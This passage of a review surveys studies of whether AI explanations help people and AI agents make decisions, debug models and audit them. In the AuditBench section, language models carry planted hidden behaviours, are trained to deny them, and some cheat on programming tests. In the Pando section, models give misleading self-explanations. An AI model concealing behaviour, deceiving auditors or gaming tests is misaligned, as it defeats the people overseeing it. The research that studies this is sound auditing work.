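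Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy to only 61.9%. According to the reanalysis, adding a heatmap of the ten most influential words raised it by another 10 percentage points, and adding similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting ten words at random raised it by 7.

The random highlights contained no information about the review or the model, so that gain must have come from people following the model more often. The same probably explains most of the gain from the real heatmap. Lai and Tan report that people who saw it agreed with the model on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who agreed with an 87% accurate model on 78.7% of reviews, chosen at random, would be right about 71% of the time. The people with the heatmap scored 72.5%, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to agree. People who got no explanation but were told that the model was about 87% accurate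 scored 74.6%.

In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked online workers whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. They chose reviews on which the model was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw influential words highlighted scored 88%. The reanalysis likewise found a behavioural value of about zero.

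The two tasks differed mainly in how much useful information people left unused. In the hotel task, people who saw only the model's answer were 25 points less accurate than the model, so anything that made them trust it more would help. In the beer task, people were already more accurate than the model. They had seen its confidence and learned after each review whether they had been right, so they had good information about when to trust it. They could gain at most 11 more points, and greater trust could do harm. Highlighting words that supported the model's answer raised their accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Following a model's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

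An advance calculation would have shown that the hotel task had far more room for improvement, but not whether to use a heatmap, similar reviews or a sentence about accuracy. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability*, Hullman notes that when explanations are computed from what the reader can already see, the task sets the limit on how much they could help, whichever method the designer picks. The calculation can therefore rule out a project, but designers need an experiment to choose between designs.

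### An audit with a simulated reader

The method also works for developers, if the designer can write the developer's task as a decision. Hullman and colleagues give the example of pictures meant to show a developer which concepts a model has learned. A study could award points for naming the concepts correctly, or for how much the developer then improves the model. They find scoring the improvement more convincing, because it measures a benefit outside the explanation.

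They tested the method on an audit in which an auditor must decide whether a language model was trained on toxic comments, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each decision, the auditor sees one prompt and the model's response. The explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool (one that uses a model's internal computation). It breaks that computation into recurring patterns, which can then be described in words.

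Descriptions of one to five patterns improved accuracy by 0 to 4 percentage points. No human auditor took part. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the descriptions and made the decisions, once with them and once without. Human auditors might use the descriptions better or worse than the model did. They would probably also look at many outputs before deciding, which could make the descriptions less necessary.

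The theorem may not cover such audits either, because it assumes that the explanation is computed from the input and the output. Two models can give the same output to the same prompt while computing it differently. Even an ideal auditor trying to determine which of the two models they have could learn something new from a tool that reads the internal computation.

### Does the reader have to be able to verify the answer?

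*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a simpler test. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI says there is a way through a maze and draws the path, which a person can check much faster than they could solve the maze. Checking saves effort even though a bad path doesn't prove that no path exists.

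Whether an explanation can help depends more on the question being answered than on the form of the explanation. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a reader can check the answer from the highlighted sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted article. But if the question is whether a film review is positive, highlighting the praise at the start isn't enough, because the writer may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. An explanation that misdescribes how the model worked can still help if it lets the reader check the answer.

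Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies to find cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In five comparisons, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and the team did better than either alone in all five. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when given just the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they were looking for a theory to fit results already published.

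Fok and Weld's standard is also stricter than requiring a positive behavioural value. They count Lai and Tan's hotel study as a failure because people with the heatmap still did worse than the model alone. Hullman and colleagues count the same study as a 10-point gain because similar readers did better with the heatmap than without it. If an organisation could let the model decide, Fok and Weld's comparison is the relevant one. If the law or the organisation's own rules require a person to decide, it matters more how much better that person does with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

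Hullman and colleagues reply that only a reader with no relevant knowledge needs direct evidence that the answer is correct. Others can combine the explanation with what they already know. This could happen in the biopsy example if the flag did not capture everything in the scan. Suppose the model reacted to a scanner artefact in a quarter of flagged patients, and only 35% of these patients are ill, compared with 95% of the other flagged patients. A doctor who had overlooked the artefact but spots it in the heatmap can skip those biopsies, which raises the score from 0.59 to about 0.60. About a third of the patients she skips are ill, so she has not verified the model's answers, but her decisions are better on average.

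Fok and Weld partly allow for this. They describe verification as a matter of degree, and agree that a lung cancer model that highlights something outside the lung should cause concern. They think such cases are rare, because wrong answers often come with plausible explanations. A right answer can also come with a bad explanation, as it does for the third of skipped patients who are ill. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often explanations expose errors in practice. It is also limited to decisions about single cases, since Fok and Weld expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing models.

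Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested verification directly in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, using the written reasoning that language models give with their answers. Nineteen students judged whether answers to competition-level maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. With about 150 judgements in each condition, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the reasoning helped. Language models that judged the answers without first working through the problems improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the reasoning. This fits Hullman and colleagues' view that the value of an explanation depends on what the reader can already do.

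Zhu and colleagues then tried to make the reasoning easier to check, using language models as judges. Rewriting the reasoning in a different style did not help, but it did help to add information from outside the original answer, such as inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at the same maths problem, or the results of an external fact-check.

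## Explanations for developers looking for faults

Fok and Weld expected explanations to be more useful for debugging than for decisions about single cases, and many developers agree. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of researchers and practitioners, 53% named debugging as a goal of their explanations, and 76% said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. But 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. Nearly a quarter had not tested whether their explanations were faithful, or had assumed they were based on what they expected. Ease of use and popularity mattered more in choosing a method than support from rigorous research, which only 29% gave as a reason.

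Checking an explanation against expectations works badly for finding faults. If the ward software gave a fast heart rate a negative attribution, a doctor could tell the developer that this looked wrong, but not whether the fault was in the model or the explanation. Debugging therefore requires faithful explanations. Depending on the fault, it may also require raw data values, explanations of many cases, or the chance to ask follow-up questions.

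### Data errors and leaked labels

A developer looking for errors in data needs to see the raw values next to the attributions. Suppose the ward software fills in every missing lactate reading with 1.5, the reference patient's value. The lactate attribution is then 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.5) = 0, the same as for a patient whose lactate was measured at 1.5. The attributions cannot show which patients had no test, but a list of the original readings would.

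In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether developers could find such errors with standard tools. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built those problems into an exercise with 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists worked through it while the researchers watched. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is readable by design because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The questions directed participants to the relevant inputs, and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding the problem.

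| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A question asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | 10% of high earners had their age replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education appeared twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
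| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in bands such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants could answer the first two questions without relying much on the explanations. The other four problems were faults in the data itself, and participants caught them only 11 times out of a possible 44. In one, only high earners had been given false ages, so the ages also leaked the label, and the model's predictions spiked at 38. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

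Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least influential inputs appeared to be the most influential. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they considered it just as ready to deploy and were no more likely to mention suspicions. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model highly for deployment. People using the GAM read their plots more accurately than people using SHAP.

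Neither study had a group that worked without an explanation tool, so it is unclear whether the tools helped or hindered. A chart of the raw ages would probably also have shown a spike at 38.

More experienced data scientists were less easily misled by the rearranged plots. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency when ten novices and ten machine-learning experts tried SHAP and two other methods in a program that requires no coding. The experts were more critical, especially of how detailed and complete the explanations were. However, the overall difference between the groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.082). Participants also rated the explanations without having to find any faults, so the experts' more critical ratings may not mean they are better at finding errors.

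Redundant inputs can confuse even a careful reader, because they change the attributions. Suppose the ward's data includes lactate twice, once in millimoles per litre and once in milligrams per decilitre. Some versions of SHAP, which account for how inputs are related, would split the lactate attribution of 1.25 into two of about 0.63. Heart rate, at 0.9, would then top the list, although nothing about the patient had changed.

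Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, prove that when an input is duplicated in more complicated models, the scores of the two copies may not add up to the original input's score. They point out that this can affect an audit of whether a model uses a sensitive trait. If another input matches that trait perfectly, two auditors of what is effectively the same model can get different results, depending on whether they count that input separately.

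Versions of SHAP that treat inputs as independent run the model on impossible patients, such as one whose lactate is 4 in the first unit and the equivalent of 1.5 in the second. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's output for them may reveal little about how it handles real ones, yet it still affects the attributions. A developer should therefore look for duplicate inputs before interpreting any attributions.

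### Irrelevant cues

A model can also give correct answers for a bad reason. For example, it might base its answer on a cue that shows which hospital took an X-ray instead of on the bone. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this if the test images contain the same cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal such a cue to a developer who did not already suspect it.

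The researchers added one of three cues to training images from a single category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other categories. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's category, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and category.

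When the developer knew what to look for, saliency maps could reveal the tag and the stripes. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. For faulty models shown hand X-rays with tags, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. They still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for models without the fault, which ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

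If the developer looks only at X-rays without tags, a map has no tag to highlight. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when it was present. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to a chosen concept, detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but someone had to think to test for them first.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw saliency maps, TCAV results or a list of influential training images, and others saw only predictions. Among participants who had not been told about possible cues, the median rating for faulty models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. The researchers concluded that the explanations were ineffective, since a rating of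 3 is not a rejection. The explanations do seem to have raised some doubt, because sound models still got a 4 from people who saw saliency maps or TCAV results. Only people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV results clearly rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective against unknown cues. Both papers compare explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that do not. A developer usually has only one model, so they may overlook a difference that can be measured by comparing two.

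The developer may also see the cue without realising that it is irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that recognising this ultimately takes knowledge of the field. In the 22 industry interviews for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewees often described interpreting models as joint work, in which colleagues in different roles compared their ideas of how a model behaved. A radiologist looking at the same maps might know at once that a mark has nothing to do with the bone.

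### Finding a fault that affects few cases

Explaining a handful of cases is rarely enough. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with sentences from film reviews in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*. They trained a model on data from which they had removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie", and the model learned to treat the word as praise. On test sentences containing it, the model was right only 47.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

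The fault is easy to see in an explanation that highlights "movie", but fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contain it. A developer who reads explanations for 20 random sentences has at best an even chance of seeing the word. They would need to read about 90 to raise that chance to 95%, and a single highlighted word may not make them suspicious. Idahl and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for showing people only cases that contained the fault, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

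The nine developers interviewed for *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) had the same problem with the written explanations that AI models give for their own answers. "In practice, we do not inspect every example," one said. They often relied on automated quality scores, and wanted to see the overall distribution of scores, then examples from different parts of it, and finally the evidence behind a particular score.

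Hossain and colleagues built a program that shows all three for explanations of answers about images. One of its scores is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the second model misread the image, so the developer needs to be able to check both. In a trial, 16 AI researchers and practitioners flagged more potential problems when using this program than when using a spreadsheet-like display. Some still preferred the simpler display for examining one case closely.

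### Choosing between models

A developer choosing between two models needs to see both on the same cases, preferably cases where they disagree. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether saliency maps help with this choice. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions, leaving about six in each of seven groups.

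Participants compared two models meant to detect trains and buses. One had been trained on correctly labelled images and the other on images in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as trains or buses, so the second model actually detected cars. After studying 32 examples, participants chose which model to deploy in various situations and which was more likely to be right about particular images.

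One group saw no maps. The other groups saw either maps from one of two common methods or "oracle" maps, which Im and colleagues had designed to reveal the answer. These groups saw the maps either with the examples only or with both the examples and the test questions.

People without maps were right 67.8% of the time. Accuracy in the groups with maps ranged from 48.9% to 80.0%, and none differed significantly from the group without them. Even people who had an oracle map for every question were right only 75.6% of the time.

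The same participants also predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. They were right 56.9% of the time without maps and between 54.2% and 68.1% with them, and again the differences were not significant. Each group had only about six people, so a benefit of 10 percentage points could easily have gone undetected, and the study does not show that maps are useless for either task.

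The participants' written comments suggest that interpreting individual maps may have distracted people from a pattern in the model's answers. When the model had found no train or bus, blurring the image did not change its answer. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, but only three of the 24 who saw maps from the two common methods did. The oracle maps seemed to help people describe the car detector's mistakes, but not to choose significantly better.

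A developer could also have made this choice without explanations, by counting each model's errors on pictures of cars. Explanations are more likely to be worth the effort when both models do equally well on the available tests but only one relies on a cue that will be missing after release. Idahl and colleagues note that Ribeiro and colleagues used such pairs in their early experiments.

### Searching a language model for unwanted behaviour

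A developer may not know what kind of fault to look for in a language model. A model might flatter people in every conversation, or favour one country only when someone asks about foreign policy. A developer who reads explanations of a fixed set of answers could miss the second fault. The developer has to try many different prompts and follow up on anything odd.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent could do this. An agent is a language model that takes a series of steps on its own, such as sending messages and running tools. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

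Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show each behaviour, two on documents describing it and two on sample conversations. They also trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than the best current models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each model and each tool.

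| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, writing its own prompts | about 35% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

Text completion is a black-box tool, meaning it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The model continues a piece of text instead of replying as an assistant. Honesty steering is a white-box tool that shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. The other white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into patterns, and a separate model trained to describe that activity in words.

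White-box tools helped only with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against admitting the behaviour. For those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat to 46.9%. They barely changed it for models that had learned from conversations and received the weaker training, and they lowered it by three to four percentage points for models with the stronger training.

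The success of the best black-box tool also depended on how the model had been trained. It succeeded in 87% of runs on the easiest models. On the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than about two points. A developer auditing a new model cannot know which of these models it resembles, if any, so the overall success rate of 58% is a poor guide to how a real audit would go.

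### Why evidence does not always help the investigator

Text completion gave the investigator the same kind of access in both rows of the table, but the success rate rose from 35% to 58% when a helper model wrote varied prompts and returned all the answers together. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it didn't use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between the evidence a tool can provide and what the investigator achieves with it.

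Sometimes a tool drew the investigator away from a better strategy. When the investigator read summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it went on to test ideas from the summaries that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort following these up. Both tools had a negative behavioural value in Hullman and colleagues' terms, since the investigator did worse with them than with chat alone.

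The investigator also sometimes had the right evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check how the model handled tests. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

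A tool can make one behaviour much easier to detect while helping little overall. Some models had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation and had received the weaker training against admitting it. The investigator identified this scepticism in only one of 16 runs with chat, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because the patterns led it to ask about AI policy. Text completion with a helper model succeeded in 15 runs without access to the models' internal computation.

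### Internal signals and what a model says when asked

A white-box tool might appear to help only because it makes a model output more information about itself, which honest answers to well-chosen questions might also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from any other benefit of the tools by controlling the explanations that models gave for their own decisions.

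Researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model saw ten facts, such as price and colour, and followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to explain the rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on facts the rule did not use, and the rest learned no explanation.

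An AI agent saw each model's decisions in ten cases and predicted the model's decisions in 90 others. In some conditions, it also saw the model's explanations or the output of one white-box tool for those ten cases. The table shows how often the agent's predictions were right.

| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | Truthful models | Misleading models | Models with no trained explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
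| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching is a kind of feature attribution that uses the model's internal computation to work out how much each fact affected the decision. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When their explanations were missing or misleading, relevance patching added about four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and most of the other white-box tools added almost nothing.

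Relevance patching and a simpler attribution method scored facts higher when the rule used them. Scores from other tools depended mostly on which fact was being scored. These tools could show, for example, that the model had encoded the car's colour, but not whether the colour affected its decision, which is what a developer looking for faults usually needs to know.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let X be a new case and Y the model's decision about it. D is the set of decisions the agent has already seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. For an agent that uses everything ideally, the gain in accuracy from adding W is at most

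√( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If W reveals nothing more, the gain is zero, however much it shows about the model's internal computation. Hullman and colleagues' theorem about ordinary explanations has a similar logic.

The benefit of relevance patching also depended on how many decisions the agent saw. When the agent saw only three decisions from models with missing or misleading explanations, patching raised its accuracy by about ten points, but the gain shrank as it saw more. A developer who can easily run a model thousands of times may therefore need a white-box tool less than one who can see only a few outputs.

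The models were small and had artificial rules, and the agent could not choose which cases to see or ask follow-up questions. These restrictions make the experiment unlike a real audit, but also easier to interpret than *AuditBench*, where a white-box tool could help either by revealing something inside the model or by prompting the investigator to ask a better question.

### When the reader is an AI agent

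An AI agent can read far more explanations than a person can. *AuditBench* compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models and ran each combination 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Human auditors could not do that many, and unlike an agent, they cannot repeat an investigation without remembering the answer. Using agents partly addresses the problem of faults that appear in only a few cases.

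The format of the explanation also has to change, because a coloured saliency map is designed for human eyes, whereas a language model may do better with a short list of inputs and numbers. More output isn't necessarily better. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of white-box tools too long and noisy for their investigator and had to filter it in several stages.

Agents can test new tools before anyone recruits developers for a study. Im and colleagues describe earlier work in which simple programs replaced human readers, and people who did the same tasks got similar results. But one of those tasks involved only two variables, so the results may not match on harder tasks. The same doubt applies to the audit of toxic training data.

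Improving the agent that reads the tools' output may not be enough if that output contains too little information. Zhong and colleagues had a second AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the first. It tested 78 versions at a cost of about $600, and the best was only one or two percentage points more accurate than relevance patching. The second agent found better ways to combine and check the available evidence, but no new source of information. In *AuditBench*, by contrast, a helper model that wrote better prompts made a large difference with the same access to the model.

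Someone still has to decide what to do about the agent's findings. A successful run in *AuditBench* meant that at least one of ten guesses was right, but the investigator did not know which. A developer would have to check each guess, using the prompts and answers that led to it. The agent's report is therefore also an explanation, and the developer may trust it too much, as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted their plots.

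## Explanations for domain experts: content, wording and timing

A developer who finds an explanation unclear can rerun the model or look at the data, but a doctor or social worker can usually see only what is on the screen. The designer must therefore decide in advance which inputs to list, what to call them, what form the explanation should take, how much detail to give and when to show it. Recent evidence on these choices comes mostly from interviews and ratings, which show what professionals like and find clear, but not always what improves their decisions.

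### Which inputs to show, and in whose words

Experts look first for the measurements they already use. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The staff tried a mock-up of software that estimates how likely a patient's treatment is to stop controlling the virus. Those who prescribe or support treatment looked first at the viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

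Poor labels made the mock-up harder to use. It numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them, so staff could not tell how old a reading was. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular staff, one participant did not know what a SHAP value was, and another wanted to see normal ranges. Most participants found the SHAP bars intuitive after a short explanation. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses about software that predicts deterioration. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, rather than routine facts such as length of stay.

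On the invented ward, the line "lactate +1.25" could therefore become "lactate 4.0, normally below about 2, taken at 02:10, up from 2.6 last night". The doctor would find this much more useful. But the ward formula uses only the latest reading, so if the trend appears in the list of reasons, she will wrongly think the software took it into account. The screen should show the model's inputs separately from other helpful facts.

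The HIV staff raised a harder version of this problem. They considered homelessness, money troubles and lack of family support important predictors of treatment failure, but the data often lacked this information. An explanation that listed housing as a factor to please the staff would be false if the model did not use it. It would be better to show housing under a heading such as "not included in this score".

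Some of them also wanted to use the explanation to choose what to do. One clinician said that if transport problems made up half of a patient's risk, they would fix those first. But as with the lactate attribution, the figure doesn't measure the benefit of changing anything, so arranging transport might reduce the risk by much more or much less than half. A heading such as "what the score is based on" is safer than "causes of risk", although a busy reader may still take the list as advice.

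Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, describe a model built around terms that experts use. It helps psychologists at a Danish online clinic choose between treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobias. Patients fill in several standard questionnaires. The model combines the answers into one score per questionnaire, then computes its prediction from those scores and some personal details. The screen can therefore list a depression score that the model actually uses, instead of separate answers.

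Kelly and colleagues interviewed five psychologists, just over half of the clinic's screening team, and concluded that the familiar scores made the model easier to interpret. However, the model learns how heavily to weight each answer, so its depression score differs from the total a psychologist would get by adding up the answers. Its familiar name could mislead someone who knows the original questionnaire well.

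### A model that reports signs of melanoma

Images are harder to explain in clinical terms because pixels have no clinical names. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* by training a model to recognize the signs dermatologists use to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole.

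Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 magnified photographs of skin lesions using a list of recognised signs. Signs of melanoma include grey patterns and thick branching lines, while a single pattern in a single colour suggests a mole. Knowing the correct diagnosis for each lesion, the dermatologists chose the signs that explained it and outlined where each one appeared. At least two dermatologists annotated each lesion.

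The researchers trained a neural network on these annotations by minimising the following quantity:

L = L_C + 10 × L_A

L_C penalizes reporting the wrong signs, and L_A penalizes relying on the wrong part of the image. To calculate L_A, the software makes a saliency map for each sign with Grad-CAM, a common method, and measures how far the map overlaps the dermatologists' outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. L_A is one minus the average overlap. The finished system diagnoses melanoma whenever it detects at least two melanoma signs.

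The table compares this with an ordinary image model that gets a heatmap after training.

| Step | Heatmap added afterwards | Chanda and colleagues' system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts supply | The diagnosis for each image | The signs that explain each diagnosis, and their locations |
| The network learns to predict | Melanoma or mole | Each sign separately |
| The diagnosis comes from | The network's own combination of pixels | A fixed rule that counts melanoma signs |
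| The highlighted region comes from | A saliency map that played no part in training | A saliency map that training pushed towards the experts' outlines |
| The doctor sees | Colours over the lesion | The name of each sign, an outline around it, and "strong" or "some" evidence |

The names of the features matter most in an explanation. Suppose a heatmap highlights the lower left of a lesion. A dermatologist who finds a grey pattern there will probably assume that the model used it, but the model may have used something else in the same place, such as a pen mark. If she finds nothing there, she can't tell what the model used. Chanda and colleagues' system names the grey pattern, so she can look for it and disagree if it is absent.

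The explanations use outlines because the two dermatologists who advised on the design disliked heatmaps. The colours hid the lesion, so the dermatologists had to keep switching back to the original photograph. Developers may want the finer gradations of a heatmap, but the dermatologists needed to see the skin to make a diagnosis.

Learning the signs did not make the model less accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for a similar network trained only on diagnoses. Its saliency maps were about 36 times as strong inside the lesion as around it, compared with about four times for the other network.

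The outlines deserve more caution than the names. The diagnosis is computed from the named signs, but the network could still detect a sign in an odd way. Training rewarded the network for producing saliency maps that resembled the dermatologists' outlines, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it relies on the areas they outlined. Chanda and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly, by scrambling the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the model's output changed.

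They then tested the system on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each clinician diagnosed the same lesions three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. From the second round to the third, trust in the system's diagnoses rose by 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

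Everyone saw the explanations in the last round, so some of the extra trust and confidence may have come from getting used to the system or the lesions. The last round also added the names, outlines and strength of evidence together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

The strength of the system's evidence did not affect clinicians' trust, which averaged 6.95 out of 10 when the system had strong evidence for at least one sign and 6.96 when it did not. Designers who add a label such as "some evidence" to make clinicians more careful should test whether it has that effect.

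The study also shows that expert vocabulary is hard to copy, because experts don't all use the same one. One annotator described most moles as a "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. The model learned to give this reason often, and many participants disagreed with that reason. Clinicians also differed more generally in the signs they chose. On a scale where two people who each pick two signs and share one score 0.5, pairs of clinicians averaged 0.28. The model and the clinicians averaged 0.27, so the model agreed with clinicians about as much as they agreed with one another.

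### Charts, rules and written accounts

Designers have more forms of explanation to choose from when the data is in tables. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested three of them with ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. The doctors read about real COVID-19 patients and saw predictions of whether each needed to be in hospital. The explanations were a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that reads as a series of if-then rules, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another). The doctors rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide.

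SHAP scored highest on both questions and the Bayesian network lowest. Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors were more divided, choosing SHAP in 44% of cases and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor, who thought aloud while answering, liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts in his head. Specialty alone does not explain the differences, though, because two doctors rating the same explanation for the same patient rarely agreed closely.

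The doctors also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately made half of them wrong. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done, and some of these patients were probably borderline. Each doctor also saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have encouraged trust. The study shows that doctors can call an explanation helpful while accepting many wrong answers, but it cannot show that the explanations caused the agreement, because nobody saw predictions without them.

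In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine doctors rated a SHAP chart of the most important inputs across all patients 4.5 out of 5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME 3.1. They praised the SHAP chart for showing at once what mattered most. These ratings have a similar problem to the previous set, because a global explanation like this chart cannot help a doctor judge whether the prediction for one patient is sound.

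Designers can also replace or supplement the chart with text. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into a short written account of the prediction. They tested the accounts on 68 members of the public, using decisions about loans. With the written account, 84% picked the correct one-sentence summary of why the loan model had made its decision, compared with 34% with the SHAP plot. But when asked what they would decide about the applicant, 44% agreed with the model in both cases.

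Data scientists were less enthusiastic. Most thought the accounts would help a general audience, but only 39% felt more confident in their own understanding, and five complained that the accounts contained assumptions that might not be correct. GPT-4 made this kind of error in one of the examples that Martens and colleagues print, writing that the applicant lived in his own house when his data listed him as renting. A bank employee who read only the account could not notice the mistake. Newer language models should make fewer such mistakes than the old one tested, but an employee still needs the original values to catch those that remain.

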